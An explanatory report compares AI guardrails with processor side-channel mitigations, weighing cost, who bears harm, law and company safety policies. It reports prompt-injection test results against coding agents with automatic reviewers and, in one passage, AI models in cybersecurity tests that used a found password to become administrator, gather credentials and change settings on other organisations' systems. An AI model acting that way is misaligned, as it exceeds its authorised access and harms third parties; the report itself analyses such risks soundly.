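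Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the products by testing how often hidden instructions in web pages and other content could mislead each one. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models with auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this gap came from the models. In bypass mode, an average of only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost no attacks left to stop. With Full Access, 19.03 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Codex's sandbox and reviewer together prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

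Automatic review spares people approval prompts, but the computing it uses can appear in a customer's usage report. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a Codex customer asks whether the reviews count against paid usage and how to disable them or run them less often. If too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI's documentation recommends adjusting the sandbox, for instance by adding a folder that the agent regularly uses. Codex then makes fewer review calls, and the reviewer still checks requests for access outside the sandbox.

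## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

One simple model fits both the administrators who switched off processor mitigations and the developers who stopped answering approval prompts. Whoever holds the switch keeps a protection on if

*yearly cost to them < harm it prevents per year × share of that harm they would bear*

Suppose a guardrail costs its operator $2 million a year and prevents $10 million a year of harm. If the operator would bear 10 percent of that harm, the guardrail saves it only $1 million, so it switches the guardrail off. Society as a whole is then $8 million a year worse off. The operator would keep the guardrail on if the cost fell to $0.8 million, or if it would bear 30 percent of the harm ($3 million).

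Engineers can lower the overhead, as they did with retpoline and with probes. Customers, courts and regulators can raise the share. The model leaves out inertia and depends on people knowing how much harm a protection prevents. Kosina and Torvalds did not know this when they argued about STIBP, so in practice people have to guess.

### Who pays and who is protected

The owner of a home PC loses some speed to its processor protections and would also suffer close to 100 percent of the harm from an attack, so the decision to keep them depends mainly on how likely an attack is. A reader who commented on Schneier's post about Ubuntu keeps the protections on a laptop he uses for browsing and programming. He turned them off on some powerful machines that run AI models and never go online, and saw gains of up to 30 percent. This is one person's account, but both choices fit the model.

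People who are the only users of their computers have another reason to think the danger is small. According to Linux kernel documentation, researchers have generally not shown that the flaws Linux protects against can be exploited from inside a browser's sandbox.

Cloud companies are a partial exception because their host protections guard tenants. But a tenant who loses data can sue or move to a competitor, so the company also bears much of the harm. That helps explain why the large providers protected their hosts without offering an opt-out, while an owner with no tenants could reasonably turn such protections off.

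| Protection | Who pays | Whom it mainly protects | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown protection on a home PC | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Core scheduling on a public cloud | Cloud company | Its tenants | Cloud company |
| Automatic checks on a coding agent | AI company or customer | Developer and employer | Developer or administrator |
| Misuse classifier on a hosted model | AI company and its customers | Mostly strangers | AI company |
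| Misuse classifier on an open-weight model | Whoever runs the model | Mostly strangers | Whoever runs the model |

Checks on a coding agent resemble side-channel protections on a home PC, since the files at risk usually belong to the developer or the employer. Yet before automatic checks became the default, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in bypass mode. People will turn off even the checks that protect them if those checks interrupt them often enough.

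The comparison is much weaker for guardrails against misuse. A patient whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack probably has no contract with the AI company and may never learn which model the attacker used. The company bears some of the harm through lawsuits, bad publicity and new regulation, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

The share also shrinks as the harm grows, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. A company worth $1 billion that contributed to a $100 billion disaster would bear at most 1 percent of the cost. Insurance may not fill the gap. Anthropic has warned that even the insurance industry as a whole might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The operator's incentive is therefore weakest for the disasters that misuse guardrails are most needed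 to prevent.

### Attackers can choose another model

A side-channel attack has to run on the machine that holds the secret. If a cloud company protects its servers, an attacker gains nothing by finding an unprotected server elsewhere, because the data is not there. But somebody who wants help writing malware can go to any model that will provide it.

A company that hosts a model can stop customers from removing its guardrails, as Google does with Gemini's core protections. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a separate check. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, but developers decide "how, if at all" to use its verdicts. A free guardrail helps developers who want one, but others can leave it out and use less computing.

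Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best hosted ones, which limits the problem for a while. According to *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, by the research group Epoch AI, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less. That estimate uses general measures such as science questions and users' ratings, so the lag could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill.

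In the model, a guardrail prevents only the harm that would not have happened anyway. If half the people it blocks could get equally good help from an open-weight model, the harm it prevents falls from $10 million to $5 million, and the operator's share of that harm falls from $1 million to $0.5 million. The operator would then switch off even the improved guardrail, which costs $0.8 million. Schneier's argument that attackers have easier methods applies more strongly to guardrails than to processors.

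This reasoning favours strict guardrails on the newest models, for which attackers have no equal substitute, and weaker guardrails as open models catch up. A year's delay still helps, since defenders can use it to fix the weaknesses found using the newer models.

### What attackers have done

Nearly nine years after Spectre and Meltdown, the public evidence of harm from these flaws consists almost entirely of researchers' demonstrations. As of 2024, Microsoft had received no reports of attacks on its customers. Readers of Schneier's post disagreed about what to conclude from the lack of reported attacks. One said he could not blame Ubuntu's developers, because he knew of no real exploits and browser makers had dealt with the most likely route early on. Another replied, "If we don't look we can not know." *Rain* supports the second reader's point, because it describes an attack that stole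 a key on Google's cloud without setting off any alarm.

AI misuse is much better documented. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" over the preceding months, ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some of the attackers used credentials stolen from business customers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few.

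Agents can also cause harm without a malicious user. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials and changed system settings. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

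This difference favours guardrails, because a manager who has seen attacks is more likely to pay for protection. But part of it arises because AI companies can read many of the requests their models receive, whereas a side-channel attack may leave no record. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in describing the dangers its products address. A count of attempts doesn't measure the harm prevented, which depends on how many would have succeeded without the guardrail.

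### Costs that faster hardware does not cure

Unlike processor mitigations, guardrails can cause false refusals, which lose a company business however little computing the guardrail uses. Suppose that $0.8 million of the $2 million in the example is for computing and $1.2 million is sales lost to false refusals. Even if computing became free, the guardrail would cost the operator $1.2 million, more than the $1 million it saves.

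Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic eased some safeguards on its Fable and Mythos models after customers complained about such refusals. Anthropic said the safeguards in the September versions would intervene 85 percent less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Those reductions could come from a more accurate classifier that lets no more attacks through or from a higher threshold that does, and the percentages alone don't show which. OpenAI, meanwhile, was tightening its checks for Astra.

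Reduced privacy is another drawback with no counterpart in the processor record. Anthropic initially required businesses using these models to let it store their data so that it could look for misuse. This monitoring can find patterns across many requests, whereas a guardrail acts on a single request. But many companies, such as banks and hospitals, have strict rules about where their data may go.

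Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a replacement that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls. In September, it promised eligible customers it would retain none of their Fable data until the replacement was ready. In late November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

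As with the reworked STIBP patch, engineers eventually found a design that customers would accept. In the meantime, though, Anthropic gave up the stored records for those customers to keep their business, which presumably left it with only the checks it could make as each request came in.

### Cheaper inference lowers the bill but not always the percentage

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold for another. It also cites a range from 10-fold to 1,000-fold across performance levels.

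Suppose the operator in the example spends $20 million a year on computing for its main model and $2 million on computing for the guardrail, which adds 10 percent to the bill. If both become 13 times cheaper and usage stays the same, the two amounts fall to about $1.54 million and $0.15 million. The guardrail still adds 10 percent, but it now costs much less than the $1 million of harm the operator avoids, so the operator keeps it on.

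Whether that is enough depends on what competitors do. Customers who compare prices or response times will still see the same percentage advantage for a rival without a guardrail. Processors were similar. A chip twice as fast loses half as many seconds to a mitigation with a 5 percent overhead, but the overhead is still 5 percent unless the mitigation is no longer needed, as on newer Intel chips.

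Usage rarely stays the same either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and finds it growing about fourfold a year. That total covers more than answering customers' requests, but falling prices have clearly not reduced it. If usage in the example rose 13-fold, the guardrail would cost $2 million again. If harmful requests grew at the same rate, it would prevent $130 million of harm, and the operator would have a stronger reason to keep it. If the extra traffic were all harmless, the guardrail's cost and benefit would both be the same as they were originally.

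The percentage does change when the costs of the model and the guardrail change at different rates. If a company kept spending $20 million on the newest model while the cost of a guardrail with the same abilities as last year's fell to $0.15 million, the overhead would drop to about 0.8 percent. But last year's classifier may not correctly classify what this year's model can write. Cascades and probes lower the percentage regardless of chip prices.

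### What the law requires

A legal penalty adds to the cost of switching a guardrail off. The operator in the original example gains $1 million a year by switching it off, because it saves $2 million and bears $1 million of harm. An expected penalty of more than $1 million a year would change its decision.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show compliance. A company that signs its safety chapter promises to write a safety framework, define the level of risk it will accept, and apply measures that keep the risk acceptable even when people try to get around them. The Code lists filtering inputs and outputs as one example of such a measure but does not prescribe a particular filter.

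A signatory can therefore replace a slow guardrail with a faster one, or drop it if other measures are sufficient, provided it keeps its risk assessment up to date. High computing costs do not excuse it from keeping a necessary guardrail. A company that declines to sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Act's timetable let the European Commission impose them from August 2026. For a company with $10 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $300 million. Even a 1 percent chance of that fine would mean an expected loss of $3 million, which is more than the $1 million gain.

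California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They may weaken the framework, but they must publish any material change and their reasons within 30 days. This resembles SPEC's disclosure rule, which lets a company test an unprotected machine if it says so publicly. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would barely equal the gain in the example even if the operator were certain to be fined once.

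Liability works more directly, by making the company pay for harm it caused. In the United States, a victim generally has to prove that the company was negligent and that its negligence led to the injury, which is difficult when a criminal decided to attack. New EU product liability rules, for products sold after December 9, 2026, count software as a product and do not require proof of negligence. They also cover defects that a manufacturer introduces through an update, which could include removing a guardrail. The victim still has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, and the rules exclude open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability raises the share of the harm that a company expects to bear, but the company can still choose to relax its guardrails.

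### What companies promise themselves

AI companies also write their own safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes the policy as centred on safeguards proportional to the risks, so more dangerous models need stronger protection. The same principle allows the company to relax safeguards if it decides a risk is lower than it had thought.

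The company can also rewrite the policy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, reports that version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced some numerical limits with qualitative ones. In response, SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed a commitment to pause under certain conditions. It introduced safety goals, which Anthropic calls nonbinding, and regular risk reports.

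Another newsletter, Memorandum, gives a slightly different account, in which Anthropic would now consider a pause only if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change, arguing that a pause by one company would not make the world safer if less careful competitors carried on.

Kaplan's argument has some force, and it applies to more than pauses. A company could make the same argument against an expensive guardrail when attackers can use a rival's model. But the commitment was about developing models, and Anthropic later launched Fable 5 with stricter guardrails than its earlier models had. The revision is evidence that competition can lead a company to weaken a voluntary promise, but it is much weaker evidence that competition will lead companies to weaken guardrails.

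### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its Form S-1, the document US regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public. Mills quotes the company acknowledging that its success depends largely on having the best models and that this could conflict with safety. The company also says that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safeguards. Nolan quotes its warning that criminals have already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks. None of these statements includes a figure for what a guardrail costs.

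Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI, concludes from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company is downplaying its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Mowshowitz also lists Fable's data-retention problems among the reasons for a disappointing third quarter, when revenue grew 45 percent to $16.8 billion. Several unpopular models and a strong competitor also contributed, so nobody can tell how much of the shortfall came from the safeguard. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors. A prospectus exists to inform investors, but the objection points to the same gap as the model: the people buying the shares are mostly not the people a misuse guardrail protects.

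Anthropic's legal form narrows that gap somewhat. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects. An independent trust can elect most of its directors. These arrangements allow the directors to keep a guardrail that loses money, but do not require them to keep any particular one. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so an outsider harmed by misuse could not.
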